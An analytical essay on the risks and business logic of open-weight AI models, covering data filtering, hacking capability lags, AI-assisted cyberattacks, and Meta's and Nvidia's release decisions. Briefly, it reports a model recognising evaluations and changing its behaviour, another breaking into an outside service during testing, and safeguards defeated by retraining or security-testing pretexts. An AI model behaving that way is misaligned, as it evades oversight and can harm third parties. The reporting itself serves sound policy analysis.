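Safeguards that developers add to a finished model tend not to survive modification. A developer could instead prevent the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with biology that could be relevant to weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data in two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a list, which a Llama model extracted from 24,453 specialist papers. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model then screens the rest, so that ordinary biology can stay in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, which was between 8% and 9% of the main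 training set.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always picking the longest answer would have got 46% of these right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

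O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The new figure is still modest, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material might be harder to obtain than computing power. The relatively harmless set of papers and questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000 to create.

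A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with the question, for example through a search tool. The person could have found that information without the model, which limits how much the model adds. No combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon. The results are good evidence that filtering can delay the recovery of specialist knowledge, but they do not show that a large, current model would be safe to release.

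Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to misuse. Hacking may also be an awkward case because it draws on general programming skill, which few developers would remove from a model they want programmers to use. Knowledge of dangerous viruses matters to far fewer customers, so a developer with purely commercial motives might accept filtering in biology and resist it in software.

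### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it reported results on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

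AISI also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and no defenders responded to the attack. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

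In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a May estimate of four months for general capability. The October figure does not show that the gap in hacking widened after July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Both estimates suggest that defenders with access to the best closed models have about half a year to prepare before an open model can do the same things.

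An open model half a year behind the leading model can be much less capable if the leader is improving quickly. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps. When an open model does catch up with such a jump, defenders face a large change all at once.

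Trailing models can still do damage. In another experiment, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. This shows what skilled users can do with an open model, but not that criminals have done it or that they would have failed with a closed model.

### Evidence of attacks

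On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using software such as ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The resellers sell access to hosted models. The NCSC's statement links open models to the rise but does not give the share of attacks that used open models or the share that used resellers.

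None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the tools gave typical attackers "no new capability", but they worked faster and more cheaply than people and searched more thoroughly. The marginal risk can still be substantial, because cheaper attacks will be more frequent and old methods harm victims as much as new ones. According to the FBI's alert, attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

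According to the alert, ARTEX works with Claude and GPT as well as with open models, but attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap, and which complied without visible objection when a user presented the work as security testing. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups to rely on commercial and open-source models, and judged that releases of capable open models probably lower the barrier to building similar tools.

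But DeepSeek also sells access to its models on its own servers. Attackers who used that service did not need the weights, and DeepSeek could have monitored and blocked them. The count of models therefore shows which developer's products attackers preferred, but it is only indirect evidence of how much they gained from downloadable weights.

ARTEX appeared in the summer of 2026, shortly before the rise in attacks. According to CyberScoop, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said at a hacker conference in November that the DeepSeek models in use were older ones with safeguards that were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, someone gave the software very simple instructions and it found a way in after 90 minutes. Much of the increase may thus be due to new software that made existing models more useful to criminals. The open models still matter,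 since the software needs a model to work, but harm from a release can appear long after an assessment has found none.

Reports from sellers of closed models are not enough to show how much open weights contribute to attacks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. For each attack, investigators would need to find out where the model ran and whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model before the company running it noticed.

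The link is much clearer for fake intimate images. Perpetrators fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and they could easily get around safeguards that the owner of a closed model could have enforced. There are identifiable victims, and Kapoor and colleagues could compare the results with what people had previously made using photo editors. However, this evidence concerns image models and is of little use for judging the risks of releasing a language model.

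### Evidence of defensive and research use

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. This case shows that an open model can help, but a closed one might have helped as much. Similarly, the examples in Kapoor and colleagues, such as Google's use of language models to explain what suspicious files do, are evidence that AI is useful for defence, whether or not anyone can download it. Open weights should matter most to a defender who cannot send confidential data to another company, or whose closed model refuses legitimate security work because it looks like an attack.

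The case for research is stronger because some experiments are impossible without the weights. AISI relies on them for part of its safety research. Researchers cannot study how a model represents knowledge internally, or how well its safeguards survive modification, by sending it questions. Owners of closed models also retire them regularly, so other scientists may be unable to repeat an experiment a year later. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could investigate how filtering affects them internally.

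Those models were deliberately modest but still useful. A model somewhat behind the best would be enough for much of this research, and developers could give vetted researchers supervised access to the weights of a more dangerous one. Research benefits are therefore a good reason to have capable open models, but a weaker reason to release any particular model that is better at hacking than everything already public.

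## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did more than any other American company to popularise open-weight models. It gave away its best language models from 2023 to 2025, kept their successor closed in the spring of 2026, and by October was giving away one strong model while keeping a better one closed. These choices can be compared with the reasons its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has given for them in essays and investor calls, and with the rules Meta has published since 2025 on when a model is too dangerous to release.

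### The releases

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, but only to researchers who applied, and its licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to copy. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Meta held back one of its four sizes because, according to its technical paper, it lacked time to test that size thoroughly for harmful behaviour. A month later, Meta released a programming model built on the size it had held back.

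Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version had 405 billion weights. Meta's technical paper described two experiments that resemble a test of marginal risk. In one, 62 employees attempted hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In the other, pairs of people planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks, some with the model's help. Neither experiment found a significant gain from the model. Meta's commercial interest and its test results both favoured release, so it is impossible to tell from this release which of them mattered.

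Fortune (2025) described Llama 4 as a "flop", with complaints that its release was rushed and its test scores may have been inflated, and signs that Meta was falling behind DeepSeek. Meta had also previewed a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but had not released it by June, according to Fortune (2025). That summer Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

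On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people). He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source, a term he uses loosely for any model with downloadable weights. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models. When an analyst asked him about it the same day, Zuckerberg replied that Meta had never released everything, that some models were becoming so large that sharing them might mainly help competitors, and that superintelligence raised new safety concerns. He did not say whether the commercial reason or the safety reason mattered more.

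The new division's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models too. Several versions followed within months:

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Weights for approved researchers |
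| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, with commercial use for most companies |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Weights, on similar terms |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights of two models; Behemoth previewed only |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights | Weights, under a standard open-source licence |
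| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed; Meta undecided about the weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed with Meta that it was the strongest American open model at the time "by quite some margin", but placed it behind Chinese models that had been out for months.

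### What Meta said it gained from Llama

Zuckerberg set out his reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would undercut a closed-model seller's. Advertising brought in more than 97% of Meta's revenue that year. He also expected the competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would not give away much of a lead.

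Zuckerberg also worried about depending on a rival. Apple decides what apps on an iPhone may do, and he complained that its rules and fees had held back Meta's products for years. He did not want Meta to end up in the same position by building its next products on another company's AI.

But Meta could have avoided that dependence by training a model and keeping it to itself. Releasing the model adds the work of outsiders. In April 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that because Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell cloud computing, it gained when the whole industry adopted the tools Meta used. His precedent was the Open Compute Project, where Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made more of the equipment, and its price fell. In the 2024 essay he said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He also told investors in February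 2024 that open models helped the company recruit.

This differs slightly from the strategy Spolsky described. Microsoft wanted cheap PCs because it sold software to the people who bought them. Meta, in Zuckerberg's account, is mostly a very large user of AI that wants its own supply to be cheap and plentiful. Cheap AI tools also complement the advertising space Meta sells, since people can use them to make more videos and advertisements. But Zuckerberg put more weight on costs and independence.

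The comparison with servers is also weaker than it looks, because a supplier who finds a cheaper way to build Meta's server can sell it to Meta, but somebody else's fine-tuned Llama does not improve Meta's own. Outsiders can lower Meta's costs mainly by writing software or designing chips that run its models more efficiently. Meta could document such savings, as it did for its servers, but the "billions" figure refers to savings from hardware designs, not Llama.

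### Selling access to the same model

In 2026 Meta began to sell access to its models, which greatly weakened the first of these reasons. The company introduced a paid developer API with Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg promising strong models "at very low cost" and noted that Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on a programming test. By September Meta was charging for its most powerful models, as SiliconANGLE reported, and had not decided whether to release the weights of version 1.3.

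Meta sells access even to the version it gives away. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists a price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs pay $0.10 and $0.20 to use the same weights, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*.

A programming job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $2.10 at the standard price and $0.14 at the cheaper one. Meta gives up $1.96, or 93% of the price, in return for the data. Some of that discount may be promotional, but it suggests that Meta values records of how people use its models.

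Those records don't fit well with the idea that Meta releases weights to learn from outsiders. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open at home sends Meta nothing. If Meta wanted usage data above all, it would do better to keep the model closed and sell it cheaply. The low price may instead limit how much business Meta loses by releasing the weights. Other hosts have to buy or rent machines and would struggle to match $0.20 per million tokens, so many customers who don't mind sharing their data will stay with Meta even though the weights are free.

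Free weights and low prices both put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend much more than Meta does on selling models. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that such companies were building AI for institutions while Meta was building it for individuals, and that spreading powerful AI widely would make it safer. Ars Technica saw the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from these companies (*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

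In the same essay Zuckerberg said that Meta intends to sell computing power. It plans to give billions of people a free personal agent, an AI that carries out tasks for them, and to auction extra computing power to those who want it. So computing could become Meta's complement, as it is for a cloud company. The October release fits this plan only partly, because Meta had adapted the model to run on Apple's desktop computers. A customer who uses it there buys the computing from Apple, the company whose control Zuckerberg had complained about two years before. Spolsky had the same difficulty with Sun and Java. Meta may think that winning over developers is worth more than the lost sales, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check.

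Zuckerberg also came to value a lead more highly. In 2024 he thought releasing a model gave away little, but in August 2026 he wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model available. He was arguing against laws that would delay American releases, but the same reasoning applies to giving away weights.

A company that thinks this way should sell its best model and give away the previous one. Suppose it earns 100 a month from its best model, but only 10 a month from that model once a better one is on sale. Suppose also that releasing a model's weights ends those earnings but brings other benefits worth 30 a month, such as goodwill and pressure on rivals. The company would then lose 70 a month by releasing its best model and gain 20 a month by releasing the older one.

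On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and said it matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Three days later, it released Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). A company that gives models away only while it trails would be expected to start charging when it catches up. Meta did start charging, but it also kept releasing large models, so catching up was not its only reason for openness.

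A cautious company would also choose this order, because an older model is usually less dangerous than a new one and outsiders have had more time to prepare for what it can do.

### The licences

Llama 2's licence allowed free commercial use unless a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users. Larger companies had to ask Meta for a licence, which it could refuse. GigaGPU's *Open-Source LLM Licensing in 2026* gives the same limit for Llama 3. Meta counted users in the month before each version came out, so the clause targeted companies that were already that large, and a start-up that passed 700 million later did not need permission.

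Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that he wanted everyone to use Llama, but that if a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell it, Meta should get part of the revenue. He did not expect large sums soon. A 2025 court filing by authors suing Meta over its training data described agreements under which companies hosting Llama shared revenue with Meta. So even in the Llama years Meta earned some money from access to its models, though very little compared with advertising.

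The early licences also banned customers from using Llama's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, provided that the resulting model's name began with "Llama". By August 2026 Zuckerberg was defending distillation in general, on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". He may well believe this, but the principle also suits Meta, which has been trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic and so has more to learn from their models than they have from Meta's.

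The two open Muse models have different licence terms. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard open-source licence lets a company of any size use, change and sell the model. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own Muse Model License, which Meta says has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", so other developers presumably must pay or ask for permission.

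Seven companies, including Together AI, Groq and Nebius, offered hosted access to Muse Spark Open on the first day, and Meta described several of them as partners. Meta did not announce what the hosts pay it, which matters for judging its motive. It earns money from the release if they share their revenue, as some hosts did with Llama, but has given up sales if they pay nothing.

Meta thus put commercial conditions on the model that customers would pay for, and almost none on the small one.

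### Three sets of rules

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would release models with moderate risk, but would hold back those with high risk until safeguards had reduced it. Meta would stop developing a model if the risk was critical, meaning that the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce that risk.

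The word "uniquely" makes this a weak test when many companies release models. Once one company has released a model that can help make a weapon, no later model uniquely enables that weapon, however much it helps.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these rules in April 2026. It added the risk that people lose control of an AI system, and it changed the main test to whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which a model can do even if others do too. The framework covers only disasters that people could not cause at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. For hacking, it compares the attacker's cost and time with what would be feasible without advanced AI. This baseline is fixed, so Meta cannot call a model harmless merely because a similar one was recently released.

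Meta also reworded its promise about critical models. It used to promise to stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. It now promises to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which means much the same. But the framework's table of thresholds is vaguer and requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".

The April framework has several specific requirements for open release:

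- Meta must assume that attackers will retrain the model, and must check whether its safeguards are robust against them. For a closed model it assumes only that they will try clever prompts.
- Before release, Meta must itself train the model further in the dangerous subject, to find out how capable an attacker could make it.
- If Meta opens a model that used to be closed, it must promptly update the published report on that model's risks.

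These rules address the main objection to testing only the version that the developer ships, but they have gaps. Meta promises each report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which allows it to publish after the weights are out. One example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses at least 80% of a set of hazardous biology requests, and 40% when attackers use a typical range of tricks, though the framework lets Meta raise these figures where the risk is greater. A refusal rate under prompting is weak evidence of what an attacker would get from a model whose weights anyone can retrain.

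Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its standards applied equally to open and closed models. The same standards can still lead to different decisions, since a closed model may meet them only because Meta monitors its use.

By October Meta was using a third set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had been evaluated under these rules for the most severe risks and "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

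### What the tests of Muse Spark found

The most detailed evidence is about Muse Spark, the original, closed model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the model probably reached the high level of chemical and biological risk before Meta added safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out one of the attacks Meta had considered. It rated the hacking risk as moderate or lower.

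The table gives some of the percentage scores behind these ratings. "Bottlenecks" are tests of the steps that Meta thinks would hold an attacker back. Meta did not name the open models in that comparison.

| Test | Muse Spark | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (VCT) | 49.7 | GPT-5.4: 49.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 46.9 |
| Bottlenecks, chemical threats | 66.7 | Three open models: 53.3, 0 and 0 |
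| Bottlenecks, biological threats | 50.0 | Same three: 56.3, 25.0 and 29.0 |
| Bottlenecks, carrying out a plan | 92.0 | Same three: 92.0, 62.0 and 33.0 |
| Hacking puzzles, one attempt (Cybench) | 65.4 | Claude Opus 4.6: 93.0 |
| Flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5 | Claude Opus 4.6: 66.6 |
| Realistic hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0 | GPT-5.4: 11.0 |

The comparison with three open models is the closest the report comes to estimating marginal risk. One of them was about as good as Muse Spark at the biological and practical steps and not far behind at the chemical ones. On these figures, releasing Muse Spark in April would have made somewhat more capability available than anyone could already download, mainly in chemistry. But the other two models were far behind, so attackers had few equally capable open models to choose from.

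Meta brought the chemical and biological risk down to moderate by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who kept trying, and monitoring suspicious behaviour over longer periods. In one test of Meta's own product, the model refused 98% of the hazardous biology requests. But the detection and monitoring exist only while Meta hosts the model, and further training can weaken the refusals. The rating of "moderate or lower" therefore applies to the Meta AI app and not to the weights.

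Muse Spark had safety weaknesses even as a closed model. Automated attackers that adapted their prompts over several turns got it to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark identified tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found signs that this changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

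In the key hacking result from April, Muse Spark completed none of ten realistic scenarios. Three months later Meta released version 1.1, which broke into an outside service during testing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article attributes the breach to a testing company that had left its test systems online with safeguards switched off, and other laboratories' models were involved in similar breaches. The testing company's lapse gave the model the opportunity, but the model still needed the ability to break in. Muse Spark Open is a later version than 1.1, so the April result is less reassuring about it than it was about the original Muse Spark.

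### From unsuitable in May to released in October

In May 2026 Wang said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*, an automated summary of a single news item, gives possible chemical and biological misuse as the reason. The April report supports Wang's statement. Meta's rules require a high-risk model to have safeguards that survive retraining before its weights are released, but the safeguards the report relied on would be lost as soon as someone downloaded the model.

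The decision also suited Meta commercially, since Muse Spark was its best model and two months later the company was charging for a newer version. But the report gives a specific reason, recorded before Wang's statement, that would have applied even if nobody had wanted to buy the model. Assessed risk explains this decision better than it explains any of Meta's others.

Five months later, Meta released the weights of a newer version, which it advertised as the most capable American open-weight model. Something other than weak general capabilities must therefore have made the release acceptable.

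Meta itself points to the safeguards. It wrote that because open weights carry their own risks, Muse Spark Open had "additional safety post-training", which is training added after the model has learned its general abilities. Users have usually managed to remove safeguards of this kind. Meta reported that they were strong in the categories it measured, but did not say in its announcement how well they held up after retraining. Meta's case would be more convincing if it had kept dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The company said in April that it filters its data, but not whether it filters more strictly for open models.

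The competition had also changed. Lambert notes that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released stronger open models in July and August. It is plausible that those models are as good at dangerous chemistry and biology as Muse Spark Open, in which case Meta's release added little risk. But Lambert ranks models by general ability, and the April tests showed that open models can differ widely on the steps that matter for weapons. A rival open model had also come close in May, and this was not enough to change Wang's mind.

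Meta also had new rules, and its board was to approve the criteria. A model that failed in May can pass in October because it is safer or because the standard is different. To tell which, a reader would need the model's rating before safeguards, its rating after Meta tried to retrain it for harm, and the threshold it had to meet under each set of rules.

Finally, version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model when it released the weights. The timing only partly supports a commercial explanation. Meta promised the weights on 10 August, when 1.2 was still its newest version, and it would have had no need to commit so early if it were simply waiting for a replacement. But Ars Technica reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks, and they took more than nine. By then Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Extra safety work and a wish to have something better to sell could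 explain the delay equally well.

Meta did not publish its full evaluation before releasing the weights. On 15 October it referred readers to a summary of results on Hugging Face and said that the full report would be "available soon". Its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, is dated 9 July, the day that model came out (Meta, 2026). It would make more sense to publish evaluations sooner for open models, because Meta can still change or withdraw a closed model if outsiders find a mistake in its evaluation.

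The small model raises fewer of these questions. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists chemical, biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks among those the company tested for, and rates the chemical and biological risks as moderate or lower. With 30 billion weights, the model is far less capable than Muse Spark, and Meta had little to lose from giving it away.

### Who approves a release

Under the April framework, the Chief AI Officer or a subordinate, the Director of Alignment and Risk, decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, is also responsible for making Meta's models succeed. In that version, the board of directors had only general oversight of the company's products and legal compliance.

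Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that no one, including him, should decide such matters alone. Meta was therefore giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He urged other AI companies to do the same.

This is a real change if the board uses it. Managers who want to launch a product could no longer relax the criteria on their own, and somebody outside the team that built the model would look at the evidence. How much it changes depends on details the essay leaves open. Zuckerberg wrote that the board can approve the criteria, but for individual releases he mentioned only a review. He did not say whether the directors can stop a launch or whether the review comes before it, and a review after open weights are released would be nearly useless.

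The directors are also not fully independent of Zuckerberg. He acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and his shares carry a majority of the votes that elect the board. Because directors are supposed to look after the company and its shareholders, they will worry about lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but they have no more financial reason than the managers to consider harm to others that Meta never pays for. An outside body with the power to refuse a release would be stronger protection.

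Meta's October announcement did not mention the board. The clearest evidence of the board's influence would be a model it had delayed or refused for failing the criteria.

The standard the board applies will depend partly on how Meta thinks about biological risk. Zuckerberg is fairly relaxed about it in his essay. He argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has seldom become a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He thinks governments should control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear.

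The low number of past attacks is relevant evidence, but it comes from a time when most people lacked the skills to carry one out, and in April Meta could not rule out that a model supplies those skills. Waiting for harmful cases is also a much better policy for a closed model such as Muse Wonder, whose safeguards Meta could tighten the day after an attack, than for Muse Spark Open.

### Why Muse Wonder stays closed

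Wang has since turned the May decision into something like a general policy. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports him as saying that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He also expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of that work to be in the United States.

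Kitson sees a conflict with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but the conflict is smaller than it seems. In the August essay, Zuckerberg was concerned about companies that train powerful models and keep them for themselves, which is different from selling access without releasing the weights. But he also writes that people should have private agents that not even Meta can look into, and that open models prevent a dangerous concentration of power. A policy of always opening the second-best model serves those aims less well than Llama did.

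"Security" could mean that Muse Wonder is too dangerous to release, and "performance" could mean that Meta does not want to give up its lead over competitors. If security is the main reason, Meta should be able to name the capability that worries it, as it did for Muse Spark in April. It should also be willing to keep Muse Wonder closed after a better model replaces it, if open models still lack that capability. If the main reason is Meta's lead, the weights should follow soon after the next launch, regardless of the test results.

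## Nvidia and Amazon: free models and paid computing

It is clear which of Nvidia's products sell better when the company gives a model away, while with Meta it takes some guesswork. Nvidia took in about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, roughly 90% of it from chips and other equipment for data centres, where companies train and run AI models. Amazon rents out computing through its cloud business, AWS, and designs its own chips. Both companies publish open-weight models, so if the complement explanation is right about any company, it should be right about these two.

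### What Nvidia gives away

Nvidia calls its open language models Nemotron. In December 2025 it announced the Nemotron 3 family, which comes in Nano, Super and Ultra sizes. Super came out in March 2026 with more than 120 billion weights, and Ultra is much larger. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presented two successors, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, along with open models for robots, self-driving vehicles, biology and quantum computing. Nvidia said on 1 December that the first Nemotron 4 model should follow in early 2027.

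Nvidia publishes more than the weights. In *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* (Interconnects, August 2026), Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models, wrote that Nvidia releases the training code and all the data it legally can. Another company can modify the code and data to train its own model, which takes far more computing than downloading a finished one. Publishing them is therefore a particularly good way to increase demand for chips.

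The licences are generous too. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt uses version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence, according to Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, the page for an adapted copy of the model. Version 1.0 of the *OpenMDW License Agreement* lets people use a model and its accompanying data, documentation and software "without restriction". Under its own licence, Nvidia (2026) also permits commercial use and modified versions, and claims no ownership of the models' output.

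A large cloud company can therefore host Bolt and pay Nvidia nothing for the model. Nvidia has little reason to object, because that company will probably buy Nvidia chips to run it. Nvidia can rely on its position in the chip market to keep its share of the gain, whereas Meta needed a licence.

### Huang's reasons and the $26 billion

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that training models teaches the company what its future chips will have to do. This is believable, because a chip takes years to design and Nvidia has to guess what kinds of model people will be running when it goes on sale. But Nvidia could learn most of this from models it kept to itself, so this is a better explanation for training models than for releasing them.

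Huang also wants AI to spread to every industry and country, and he called open innovation "the foundation of AI progress" when he announced Nemotron 3. That goal explains the release, and a chip seller would want the same thing.

Nvidia's spending on open-weight models is less certain than headlines suggest. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company would put $26 billion into them over five years, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and executives' comments to WIRED. But AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the sum in the filing as agreements to rent cloud computing through fiscal year 2031. Nvidia said the agreements were for "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings", and DGX Cloud is a computing service it sells. Open models probably account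 for well under $26 billion of these agreements, although Nvidia's total spending on them would also include salaries and its own machines.

Nvidia could easily earn back even the whole sum. The commitments peak at $6 billion a year. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so about $8.6 billion of extra sales, or 4% of its fiscal 2026 revenue, would cover a peak year. Some of the rented machines presumably contain Nvidia chips, so part of the money would return to the company.

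### Do the models favour Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia does not tie the models to its hardware. Unsloth, for example, gives instructions for running a compressed copy of Bolt on an Apple computer. But Nvidia trained the larger Nemotron 3 models in a four-bit number format that its newest chips handle directly, so somebody using another company's chips may have to convert the weights and accept lower speed or quality. A fair test would compare the cost of the same task on each company's best chips, and Nvidia's customers would be the right people to run it.

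Nvidia sells most of the chips for large AI models, so it can expect to gain from nearly any growth in their use, even without locking customers in. That includes the use of models that other companies paid to train, so Nvidia could save money by leaving the training to Meta and the Chinese developers. According to The Decoder, Nvidia is releasing its own models in response to the dominance of Chinese open models and to try to keep developers on its hardware. If the best free models were one day designed around Chinese chips, Nvidia could lose sales.

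Nvidia sells computing, but some of its work reduces how much computing its models need. It promises that Nemotron 4 Super will generate text five times faster, and it advertises Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model for making quick choices within a larger system, as a way to use less computing. If a model halves the computing per task, Nvidia sells more chips only if customers run more than twice as many tasks. Nvidia seems to be betting that they will. An inefficient free model would also lose users to an efficient one from another company.

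The more serious weakness in the case is quality. When Amazon (2026) introduced its own open model, Ergo, it published scores for many competitors, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Muse Spark Open | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 3.7 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
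| Programming (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 0.0 | 5.1 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Programming (Amazon's private tasks) | 4.1 | 28.1 | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 |
| Professional work (AutomationBench-AA) | 3.0 | 49.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 78.7 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 84.4 |

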